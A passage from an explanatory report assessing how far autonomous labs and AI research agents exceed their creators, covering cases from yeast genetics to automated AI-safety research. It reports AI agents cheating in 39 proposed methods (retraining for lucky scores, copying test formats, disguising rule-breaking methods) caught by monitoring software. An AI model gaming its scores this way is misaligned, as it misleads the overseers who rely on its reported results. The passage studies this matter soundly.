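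Jewett thought the recipe resembled his own, but he still told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal". He thought combining AI with autonomous laboratories could help get medicines to patients sooner. These views are compatible, because a system can be useful for improving recipes even if it starts from someone else's.

The result clearly meets only one of the four meanings of "exceed", in that the system beat the best published result for one protein on one measure of cost. The system probably also did better than any individual designer could have alone, though nobody tested this. It is unknown whether it did better than its creators could have as a team, partly because the team included specialists in cell-free synthesis who helped produce the result. It is also unknown what Jewett or another leading expert could have achieved with Ginkgo's robots and 480 plates.

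## Whether autonomous laboratories have made discoveries

GPT-5 and Ginkgo reduced a cost from $698 to $422 per gram. Chemists already knew how to measure that cost, so the improvement is easy to see. Showing that a laboratory has discovered something is harder, because a discovery has to be both true and new.

Suppose the ten chemists' robot produces a white powder, and their program reports that it is a compound nobody has made before. The chemists have to check what the powder is, since it might be a mixture of two ordinary substances. They also have to check that nobody made the compound earlier, but they can never be completely sure of this, because a literature search won't find unpublished results in another group's notebooks.

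### Adam and the missing yeast genes

The computer scientist Ross King and his colleagues built Adam, the first machine with a good claim to a scientific discovery. It went into service at the end of 2005. Biologists knew that baker's yeast contained certain enzymes, because they could observe the reactions these enzymes speed up, but they didn't know which genes the yeast used to make them. Adam's task was to find those genes.

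For each enzyme, Adam looked up genes that make the same enzyme in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar ones. To test a candidate, it grew yeast that lacked the gene, with and without chemicals related to the enzyme's reaction, and compared its growth with that of normal yeast. Adam could start about 1,000 experiments a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*.

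King and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2009 that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no earlier evidence passed a statistical test at the 5% level. If all 20 had been wrong, about one would have passed by chance. For one enzyme, Adam proposed three genes, and the researchers confirmed them with manual experiments.

These discoveries were small but real. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* reports that people had supplied almost everything Adam reasoned with, including a model of yeast metabolism, a database of genes and standard search programs. They had also fixed the form of its questions, so Adam could investigate which gene codes for an enzyme but not why yeast needs that enzyme.

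King's next robot, Eve, found new drug candidates against *Plasmodium vivax*, a malaria parasite, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology*. Most drug candidates fail in later tests, so finding one is a more tentative result than finding a gene.

### The A-Lab's 41 materials

In November 2023, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder, a materials scientist in Berkeley, reported in *Nature* that its autonomous laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new inorganic materials in 17 days. The lab started with 58 target materials that calculations predicted would be stable. Software trained on published recipes chose which powders to mix and how hot to bake them, and robots did the mixing and baking. When a recipe failed, an active-learning program used the result to choose another. Recipes based on the literature produced 35 of the 41 materials, and the active-learning program's recipes produced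 the other six.

The lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software compared each measured pattern with the one calculated for the target. A synthesis counted as a success if the target seemed to make up at least half of the sample.

In a 2024 paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, the chemists Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reviewed the A-Lab's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. Some of the automated matches were too poor to show what was in the sample, and some of the compounds were already in the literature.

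The most common problem, affecting about two-thirds of the claimed successes, was disorder. In the predicted crystals, each element had its own positions, but in a hot powder similar atoms often swap places at random. Magnesium and nickel, for example, can share the same positions in an oxide in any proportion, and chemists have long known about such mixtures. A crystal in which the two metals occupied separate positions would be a new material, and its diffraction pattern would usually show some extra, weak peaks. If these are missing, the powder is probably the known mixture.

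Ceder conceded that a person could have analysed the diffraction patterns better. He defended the work as a demonstration of how much an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair description of the robots, but the paper had also claimed new materials, and this was the claim its critics rejected. The paper later received a correction, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

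The A-Lab had been announcing a new material about every ten hours. If a careful chemist needs two days to check each one, the claims arrive almost five times as fast as the chemist can check them. Software can check them faster, but the A-Lab's software failed at this step. A wrong identification also harms later experiments, because the program uses it to choose the next recipe. The A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American, so it depends even more on automated analysis that chemists can trust.

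### 1,933 hypotheses about yeast

King's group, now at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, has since added language models to its robots. In September 2026, the university announced the latest results as biological discoveries made with minimal human help (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), a journal article published earlier that year, describes the experiments.

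People decided that the system would study how nutrients change yeast's resistance to poisons and other stresses. Software then looked for patterns in about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and linked them to measurements of amino acids in mutant strains. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, including one that yeast with less of the amino acid arginine resists caffeine better. Language models designed the experiments, and robots grew the yeast and measured it. People prepared solutions, moved some of the plates and reviewed each experiment for safety.

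The system ran experiments on eight hypotheses, one of which came from its own earlier results, and checked a ninth against data it already had:

- Three came out as predicted, though one of them only in part. In that case, glutamate made yeast more sensitive to a chemical called spermine, but it didn't build up inside the cells as the hypothesis required.
- Three had the opposite effect to the one predicted.
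- Three showed little or no effect.

When a nutrient did have an effect, the system had predicted the direction correctly in three of six cases, as would be expected by chance. This is no evidence that its predictions are good, though six cases are too few to conclude that they are worthless.

A wrong prediction can still lead to a discovery. The system expected lysine, another amino acid, to make yeast more sensitive to a very sugary solution, but found that lysine protected it. The hypothesis that came from earlier results is more encouraging. After testing glutamate with formic acid, the system looked for substances in the cells that correlated with better growth. It chose the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock, aminoadipate, and found that it partly protected yeast from the acid. Brunnsåker and colleagues believe that nobody had shown this before, but they caution that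 aminoadipate and formic acid are each very toxic to yeast on their own. If one has already stopped most of the growth, the other has less left to stop, so the combination can look protective when it isn't.

In *Genesis* (2024), King's group argued that models of living cells are beyond human intuition and that AI systems are now better than people at this work. The yeast experiments don't test the second claim, because the robots didn't also test eight pairs of nutrient and stress picked by a biologist or drawn at random. Without such a comparison, it isn't clear that the 1,933 hypotheses were a better guide than an ordinary hunch.

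### A calibration rule for diamond

The A-Lab's software accepted results it should have rejected. A group of AI agents at the Institute of Science Tokyo did better at rejecting such results, according to the October preprint *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026).

The agents experimented on a diamond with many flaws, each consisting of a nitrogen atom next to a gap in the crystal. Each flaw has a spin, which makes it behave like a tiny magnet. Microwave pulses change the spin, and the flaw's glow under a laser shows the result. The flaws all respond slightly differently to the pulses, so researchers have to make calibration measurements before they can predict the combined glow.

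People built the apparatus, described it to the agents, set safety limits and asked for a theoretical question about information that the diamond could help answer. The agents chose the specific question, which was how few calibration measurements are enough to predict the glow after every series of up to L pulses that differ only in phase (their timing within the microwave cycle).

Choosing it took about 30 hours, during which an agent in the role of principal investigator rejected 75 proposals as already known, wrong, unimportant or impossible to test. The proposing agents also kept repeating a few ideas, which made up 52 of 56 early proposals, until another agent told them to avoid those ideas.

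The agents proved that L pulses require L² + 1 measurements. A single pulse requires two, one without the pulse and one with it, because its phase doesn't affect the glow. Three pulses require ten, while the original proposal had only shown that 91 would be enough.

To test the rule, the agents planned to calibrate with some series of pulses and predict the glow after four others. The principal investigator rejected the first design, which used 14 calibrations, because ordinary interpolation between the measurements would have given the same predictions as the rule. The second design used only the ten calibrations the rule requires, and with these the rule and two interpolation methods gave different predictions.

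In the first full run, the rule met all ten accuracy criteria that the agents had set in advance. But the run also included control pairs of series that should have produced the same glow, and their results differed. The signal had been drifting all morning, and it jumped by 2.9% at 11:48, when somebody switched on the lights. The agents called the run inconclusive, although it had met their accuracy criteria. They changed the procedure and measured for another six hours. This time the controls passed, and a quantity that the rule had predicted to be 39.7 ± 1.3, and both interpolation methods had predicted to be zero, was measured at 40.0 ± 0.4.

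This is better evidence of scientific judgment than anything in the invented worlds, where the instruments always worked as designed. Whether it is also a discovery depends mostly on the proof. The measurements show that a real diamond behaves enough like the mathematical model for the rule to predict well in four cases. Only the proof can establish that nine calibrations would have been too few.

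Mansouri and colleagues report that other AI agents checked the proof and the manuscript, but they describe no checks by outside physicists. An agent also judged whether the rule was new by comparing it with the five closest papers it found. A specialist in quantum control might know of an older result, under another name, that the agent missed.

### Which coin flips look random

Collecting data takes far less time in psychology, where researchers can recruit people online. *AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Stanford, describes a system that proposes theories of how people think, designs an experiment to tell the theories apart, pays volunteers to take part and revises the theories. Collecting the data for each experiment took less than an hour.

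The team chose the question of why some series of coin flips look more random than others. HTHTHTHT and HTTHHHTH are equally likely with a fair coin, but most people think the second looks more random. The system started with four theories from the literature, which the team had written as short programs. It scored possible pairs of series by expected information gain to choose which pairs to show people.

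The system made three separate attempts, running three experiments in each, with 40 participants per experiment. According to the best theory it found, people compare a series with a mental picture of a typical random one, which has a certain share of heads and a certain rate of switching between heads and tails. HTHTHTHT switches at all seven opportunities, while HTTHHHTH switches at four. If people's mental picture has a switching rate of about 60%, the second series is much closer to it.

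On the combined data, this theory explained 66% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 56% for the best of the four starting theories. Because people's answers are inconsistent, no theory could have explained more than about 80%. Two of the three attempts clearly beat all the starting theories, and the third beat the best of them only slightly.

However, the system did not beat the published theories themselves. Prystawski and colleagues point out that their starting theories are adaptations of the originals, and in one case a simplification. They also call most of the new theories conservative revisions. The winning theory is close to an old idea about mental prototypes, but adds a more flexible way of measuring distance from the prototype.

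It is also unclear which theory is true. The third attempt ended with a different kind of theory, in which people estimate how likely a fair coin is to have produced the series. It makes similar predictions but describes a different mental process. Better predictions are useful, but a psychologist who wants to know how people judge randomness still has to choose between the two theories.

### An additive that surprised chemists

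OpenAI's work with Molecule.one, a chemistry company, raised the yield of a known reaction by finding something that chemists apparently had not known. The reaction, Chan–Lam coupling, joins carbon to nitrogen, a bond that many medicines require. It gives low yields with primary sulfonamides, a group of compounds that drug makers often use. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO, which raised the yields.

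People gave the model the broad goal of improving one of several important types of reaction. It generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists chose four of the highest-ranked to test. Molecule.one's system, Maria, turned the plans into laboratory instructions and ran them. For the TEMPO proposal, Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds, and GPT-5.4 used the first round's results to suggest experiments for the second. The second round showed that a much cheaper relative of TEMPO works almost as well.

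The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of starting materials. The yield rose for 11 pairs and more than doubled for eight of them.

Repeating the reactions by hand was a useful check because reactions in tiny volumes can behave differently from those in ordinary glassware, but the chemists who did it belonged to the project. Four outside experts read the preprint, and OpenAI takes their assessments as evidence that the result is new. Experts can spot an earlier publication or a bad argument by reading a preprint, but another laboratory would have to run the reaction to show that it works there.

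*The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, a post by sjastrzebski on behalf of Molecule.one, describes the system as largely autonomous, while OpenAI calls it "near-autonomous" and considers human judgment essential. OpenAI's description fits the facts better, because chemists chose which four proposals to test. OpenAI reports that three of the four held up in the laboratory, and the chemists deserve some of the credit for that success rate.

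A combination of known things is a discovery, though usually a modest one, if nobody had made it before and it works. Many human discoveries are of this kind, including Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. The same standard applies to GPT-5.4, which a sceptic might say only combined a known reaction with a known oxidant. Olivier Elemento, a biologist, made a similar point about Robin and Google's Co-Scientist, two systems that propose hypotheses in medicine. Clinical Laboratory International reports his observation that their confirmed hypotheses mostly recombine facts already in the literature.

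### The dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* that its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists." Within days, a biologist in Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same enzymes for years.

Anthropic's biologists asked AI agents to search a DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. An agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for one odd-looking enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes.

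The agents found this in data that people had already collected. Anthropic has a laboratory for following up such leads, but human scientists do all the work there, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) notes. So the find, whatever its merits, is weak evidence of what a system gains by choosing its own observations.

Nobody knows what the enzymes do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said they could be a new way to edit genes. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the results were very interesting but preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. The results have not been peer reviewed.

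The Copenhagen biologist, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, says his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding". According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first saw the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the accompanying RNA molecules more than a year ago. He also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports his account.

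Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists have no access to those conversations. That first point doesn't contradict Mestre, since he had not published. If his dates are right, his group found the enzymes before Anthropic did.

Whether the agents found the enzymes independently matters more for judging Claude's ability. If they did, they took less than a day of searching to match a finding by specialists, which would be impressive even though they came second. If Claude had learned about the enzymes from Mestre's drafts, the agents may have partly relied on recall. An outside auditor could largely settle this by searching Claude's training data for text from the drafts.

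### What the makers could have found themselves

| Case | Who chose the question | Who ran the experiments | Main claim | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | People | Robot | Genes for yeast enzymes | Makers, by hand |
| A-Lab | People, from calculated targets | Robots | 41 new materials | Outside chemists, who rejected the claim |
| Chalmers yeast system | Software, within a topic people set | Robots, with some human help | Effects of nutrients on stressed yeast | Journal reviewers |
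| Diamond spins | Agents, within a field people set | Agents | L² + 1 calibrations are enough | Other AI agents |
| AUTO-PSYCH | People | Software, with online volunteers | Better predictions about coin flips | Makers, on data from other attempts |
| Chan–Lam coupling | GPT-5.4, then chemists picked from its proposals | Robots, with some human help | TEMPO raises yields | Makers by hand; four outside readers |
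| Anthropic's enzymes | People | Agents searched existing data; people did the lab work | A new enzyme system | No peer review yet; another group claims priority |

None of the makers gave a team of human experts the same equipment, budget and time, so any judgment about what people could have done is partly a guess.

King's team could have found the genes Adam identified, with enough patience, since the researchers did the confirming experiments themselves. A good solid-state chemist could have made the A-Lab's powders with the same furnaces, and would probably have identified them more reliably. The people who built the Chalmers system could also have done its yeast experiments. They could not have read all 60,000 facts, but it isn't clear how much those facts helped the system choose.

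The Stanford team included specialists in the kind of theory that AUTO-PSYCH writes, and the winning theory differs only slightly from one of their own starting points, so they could very likely have written it themselves. The system saved them the labour of trying many versions and running nine experiments.

The TEMPO result is harder to dismiss in this way. Any chemist with Maria's robots could have tested ten oxidants, and TEMPO would have stood out if it was among them. But the team found the suggestion to test oxidants on this reaction surprising, so perhaps they would not have tried it soon themselves. GPT-5.4 therefore probably produced a useful idea that the team lacked, although chemists elsewhere might have had it.

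The diamond rule is the strongest candidate for a result beyond what the agents' creators would have produced, because agents chose the question, proved the answer and designed the test. But proving such a rule takes mathematical skill more than equipment. A physicist who thought of the question might have answered it in a few weeks, though Mansouri and colleagues don't report having tried.

If Mestre is right, people could have found the enzymes themselves, because his group did so without 950 agents and he first saw them in 2022, before he began working with Claude. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for the kind of search its agents finished in 21 hours.

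## When the experiments are on AI itself

AI research is the most literal test of whether a system can exceed its creators' technical ability, because their technical ability is the ability to build AI. The chemists' program could become better at raising yields than the people who built it without surpassing the programmers among them in their own field. A system can also collect its own data easily in AI research, because the experiments are mostly training runs, and a program with access to enough computing power can start one without a robot or a technician.

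Experiments on AI give empirical results, although they involve no physical laboratory. A researcher who changes the training code usually can't work out by reasoning whether the trained model will be better, so she has to train it and test it. A training run is closer to a game of Go than to a chemical reaction in that it is a computation, and its result follows from the code, the data and the random numbers used. But developers rarely have a much quicker way to find that result than to do the run. When the score is the time a program takes on a real chip, the result is a physical measurement. A system learns mostly about AI from such runs, not about chemistry or biology.

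### Edit, run, measure, keep or discard

In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released Autoresearch, which runs the simplest version of the loop. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model. It then trains the model for five minutes on one graphics chip and measures how well the model predicts text held back from training. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries another.

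The score is in *bits per byte*, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of the text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. Training involves random numbers, so the same code can score slightly differently each time. An agent that keeps every apparent improvement will therefore sometimes keep a change that scored better only by chance.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system that retests small improvements with different random seeds before accepting them. It has nine agents: three read the log of past experiments and propose new ones, and six edit the code and run it. The agents criticise one another's proposals before running them, keep a list of dead ends, and regroup around new ideas when a team stops making progress.

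AutoScientists started from Karpathy's code, which scored 0.998 bits per byte, and reached about 0.978 in 34 experiments, or less than three hours of training. Autoresearch needed 65 to reach the same score. Gao and colleagues then gave both systems a version of the code that AutoScientists had already improved. Autoresearch tried 100 more changes and kept none. AutoScientists tried 93 and kept seven, which lowered the score from 0.9777 to 0.9730, though one of the seven seems to have been a repeat measurement of the starting point.

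That comparison was between two AI systems, so it doesn't show that either is better than people at training small language models. Gao and colleagues also compared AutoScientists with people's work in two ways. On 24 machine-learning tasks in biomedicine, they ranked it against people's entries on public leaderboards. It did better than about 74% of the entries on average, but only about 46% on the imaging tasks. Public leaderboards usually include casual entrants as well as specialists, so these results are a long way from showing that it can beat the best experts.

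The other comparison was with Kermut, the strongest existing method on a standard test of predicting how mutations affect proteins. AutoScientists modified Kermut's code and judged the changes using measurements from one of the test's 217 datasets. Gao and colleagues then ran the new method, unchanged, on all 217. The average correlation between predicted and measured effects rose from 0.657 to 0.700. This beats the best published result, but the agents started from code written by experts.

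### A learning rule that no person designed

People have also handed over a more basic part of AI design. In reinforcement learning, a *learning rule* specifies how to change an agent's network based on the results of its actions. A simple rule might make an action more likely if it earned more reward than the agent had predicted. Experts usually design such rules by trial and error and write them as equations.

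A DeepMind team that included David Silver reported in *Nature* that a system had found a better learning rule from experience (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025). The rule is a second neural network, called the *meta-network*. Its weights start random, so at first it changes the agents in random ways. Many agents, each in its own environment, learn by this rule for a while. The system then calculates how small changes to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, and adjusts it in the direction that would have helped. After many rounds, the meta-network has become a rule that makes agents learn quickly.

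The team first developed a rule on 57 Atari games, then used it to train new agents on two sets of games that hadn't been used to develop it. A later version also drew on those two sets, and the team tested both versions on games outside all three sets, including NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. On several hard benchmarks, the rules did about as well as the best existing ones or better. They also improved as the team added more, and more varied, environments to the discovery process.

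The idea advanced a good deal in the five years after *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, in which Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) trained a learning rule entirely on toy problems. That rule reached only "non-trivial performance" on Atari.

This is one of the better cases of a system exceeding experts at AI design, because many groups had spent years improving the rules it was compared with. However, people chose the games and built the method that searched for the rule. Every game also gave the agents a reward, so the system never had to define success.

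### Contests with people for a higher score

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes a test that the company runs on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

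Anthropic reported this about its own models and warns readers not to rely on the figure of 52. The possible speedup depends on how inefficient the program was at the start. A program that wastes 98% of its time can become 50 times as fast, while one that wastes half can only double in speed. The comparison with a person was also uneven, and Anthropic doesn't say how long Claude worked or how far a person would get with several days. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same code is better evidence of progress. The comparison with a person does suggest that Claude now beats a skilled researcher working for one day on this kind of task.

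In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The measure was

share of gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60% and the ceiling was 80%, a method that got the strong model to 70% would have recovered half of the gap. Two researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, in a total of 800 hours of agent time and with about $18,000 of computing.

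The agents designed every experiment themselves, so this was a closed loop. But two people working full time for a week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and how to score it, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones it sells.

A larger comparison followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each kind, five agents worked in parallel and shared their results. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and received scores on three to five tests. It then revised the method and repeated the process for up to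 48 hours.

For comparison, 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the problems. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten kinds of behaviour, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%.

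Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and refine their ideas. For each kind of behaviour, the agents had about 150 scored attempts, against about four human ideas. If the human and AI ideas had been equally good on average and equally varied, the agents would still have produced the best one about 97% of the time for each behaviour, and would have won all seven comparisons more than 80% of the time.

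The scoring made seeing results even more important. The overall score was the geometric mean of the test scores, so a method that did well on two tests and made no progress on a third got zero. Someone who sees the scores can notice this and fix the method, but the researchers had no chance to do so, and for three of the seven kinds of behaviour, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. The study is good evidence that trying and revising works better than submitting a single proposal, and weaker evidence that the agents had better ideas.

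Chen and colleagues also tested the value of human ideas more directly. They started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so once agents can test and revise, an expert's starting idea seems to add little on tasks like these. Five agents working for 48 hours also cost less than one of the researchers working for eight hours, not counting the chips.

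Claude Sonnet 5 then worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best one raised the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. This is the closest anyone has come to comparing such a system with the team that builds frontier models, and the team did better even though Sonnet 5 was optimizing directly for the audit score. Sonnet 5 still achieved most of the released version's improvement over the early one, using about 2,400 training examples.

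Monitoring software caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed in the main experiments. In most of the 39, an agent retrained the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, an agent copied the format of a test or disguised a method that broke the rules. None of the 39 became the reported winner.

### Research questions that come without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to raise. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the tables of data given to a model no longer resemble those it can handle. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question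 for six days and had to write a paper. It had $3,000 to spend on running the model and more for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

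The research itself was poor. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them for less interesting ones when the results were weak. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried and rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it began arguing that no approach of this kind could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

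The agents had AI reviewers, which noticed many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. The agents' own review program never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, the model spent its money too quickly instead. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on small experiments, and had little left to test its best idea properly. It did find a real dataset, but it had no new result either.

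Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that AI had written the papers, they had their own answers to the questions, and they helped write the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The original authors spent months on their papers and the agents had six days, although the agents did not run out of both time and money in any run. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra. Still, the faults were basic. For example, both papers broke the conference's page limit, though the agents had instructions about length.

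In this study, people had already chosen the question. The agents lacked the judgment to decide what evidence would answer it or to recognise when an approach had failed.

A benchmark of 25 machine-learning topics shows a milder form of the same weakness. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four research systems on how well they wrote code, ran experiments and drew conclusions. All four scored lowest on drawing conclusions. The paper's own system keeps a record of what past experiments showed, and runs a small pilot when that record doesn't settle whether a new experiment is worth running. It scored 0.58 out of 1 for its conclusions, compared with 0.44 for the next best system, so better tools can reduce the weakness. However, a language model graded the systems, and it may miss faults that an expert would see.

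### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic has published several measures of how much of its own work Claude now does:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code in Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May 2026) |
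| Share of difficult moments at which Claude suggested a better next step than the researcher took | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

All of these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own models judged the results in every row except the first. The last row comes from a September 2026 post and covers work that Claude leads under human supervision. Such a share can rise because Claude becomes more capable, but also because staff get used to delegating or give Claude more of the work that suits it.

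The most direct evidence about judgment comes from a test of choosing next steps. Anthropic searched its researchers' sessions and found 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to each of those points and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether Claude's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time.

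Suppose a researcher's work consisted only of these two kinds of moments. Claude would make the better choice more than half the time only if fewer than about a third of the researcher's moves were strong. Anthropic's test therefore supports using Claude to catch a researcher's mistakes, but not to take over from a good researcher.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This too is a company's judgment of its own system. OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

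The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes that such systems are improving ever faster. In his September essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, he argues that OpenAI's results on real research tasks have stayed flat. If he is right, the steep rise Anthropic reports in the share of work that Claude leads may partly reflect changes in how people use it. But Naam's argument is about OpenAI's models, so he and Anthropic could both be correct.

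### Whether judgment can have a score too

These results suggest that AI systems do very well when someone gives them a score to raise, and much worse when they have to decide what is worth finding out. With a fast and reliable score, an agent can have 140 bad ideas out of 150 and still succeed, because the score shows which ones are good. But a poor choice of question or dataset may not become apparent for months, so an agent can't try 150 choices and keep the best.

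In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put this pattern to a harder test, because their system improved a research agent. Their company, Weco AI, builds agents that raise scores on machine-learning and programming tasks. The experiment had two loops. In the inner loop, one of these agents worked on a set of tasks with a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrote the first agent's code and had the new version do the tasks. If the new version's solutions got a better average grade on data the new version had never seen, the next rewrite started from that version.

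In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's commercial agent, which its engineers had spent two years developing. The final version also matched or beat the commercial agent on four outside tests. One of these involved improving a weather-forecasting program, a kind of problem not included in the training tasks.

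By these measures, the loop built this kind of agent as well as or better than Weco's whole team had. That is a stronger claim than beating one designer, and the results on outside tests are hard to explain as luck or overfitting. But Weco tested its own product, and the winner included the team's work, since the loop started from a simplified version of an older Weco agent and the commercial agent did the rewriting. The loop changed only the software around the language models, and the models came from Google and Anthropic.

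One of the changes also fixed a faulty scoring program that had marked a whole task as failed whenever a single test case failed. Some of the rise in the grade may have come from this fix, which shouldn't affect the outside tests.

People chose the tasks and the grade, so the experiment fits the pattern and doesn't show whether an agent could choose questions well. It does show that a grade can measure a broad skill, because raising an agent's grade across several kinds of research task also made it better at an unfamiliar kind. If someone could grade the choice of research questions in the same way, a similar loop might improve that too.

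AI reviewers might be able to provide such a grade. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers correctly identified many of the faults in two papers, and they note that a reliable judge of research quality could speed up progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

It is also unclear whether an agent that is better at research tasks is better at improving agents, which it would have to be for progress to speed up. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by replacing the commercial agent in the outer loop with an improved version from halfway through the run. Over three runs with each, the average grade was 0.780 with the improved version and 0.782 with the commercial agent. The runs varied too much to show a difference, and the researchers say that settling the question would have cost too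 much.

Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if it never learns to choose questions well. In its view, major new ideas in AI are years apart, and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People could then set directions, which Anthropic puts at less than a tenth of the work, while Claude does the rest. Anthropic offers no measurement of that share, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

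## What slows learning from real experiments

Even an agent that always chose good questions would have to wait for experimental results. In some fields, waiting takes up nearly all the research time, so faster thinking makes little difference.

Suppose the ten chemists turn to a new drug and test each version in mice. Each round takes 30 days, with one day to design the experiment and 29 to run it. A program that designs experiments instantly would shorten the round to 29 days, so the chemists would complete 12.6 rounds a year instead of 12.2, an increase of only about 3%.

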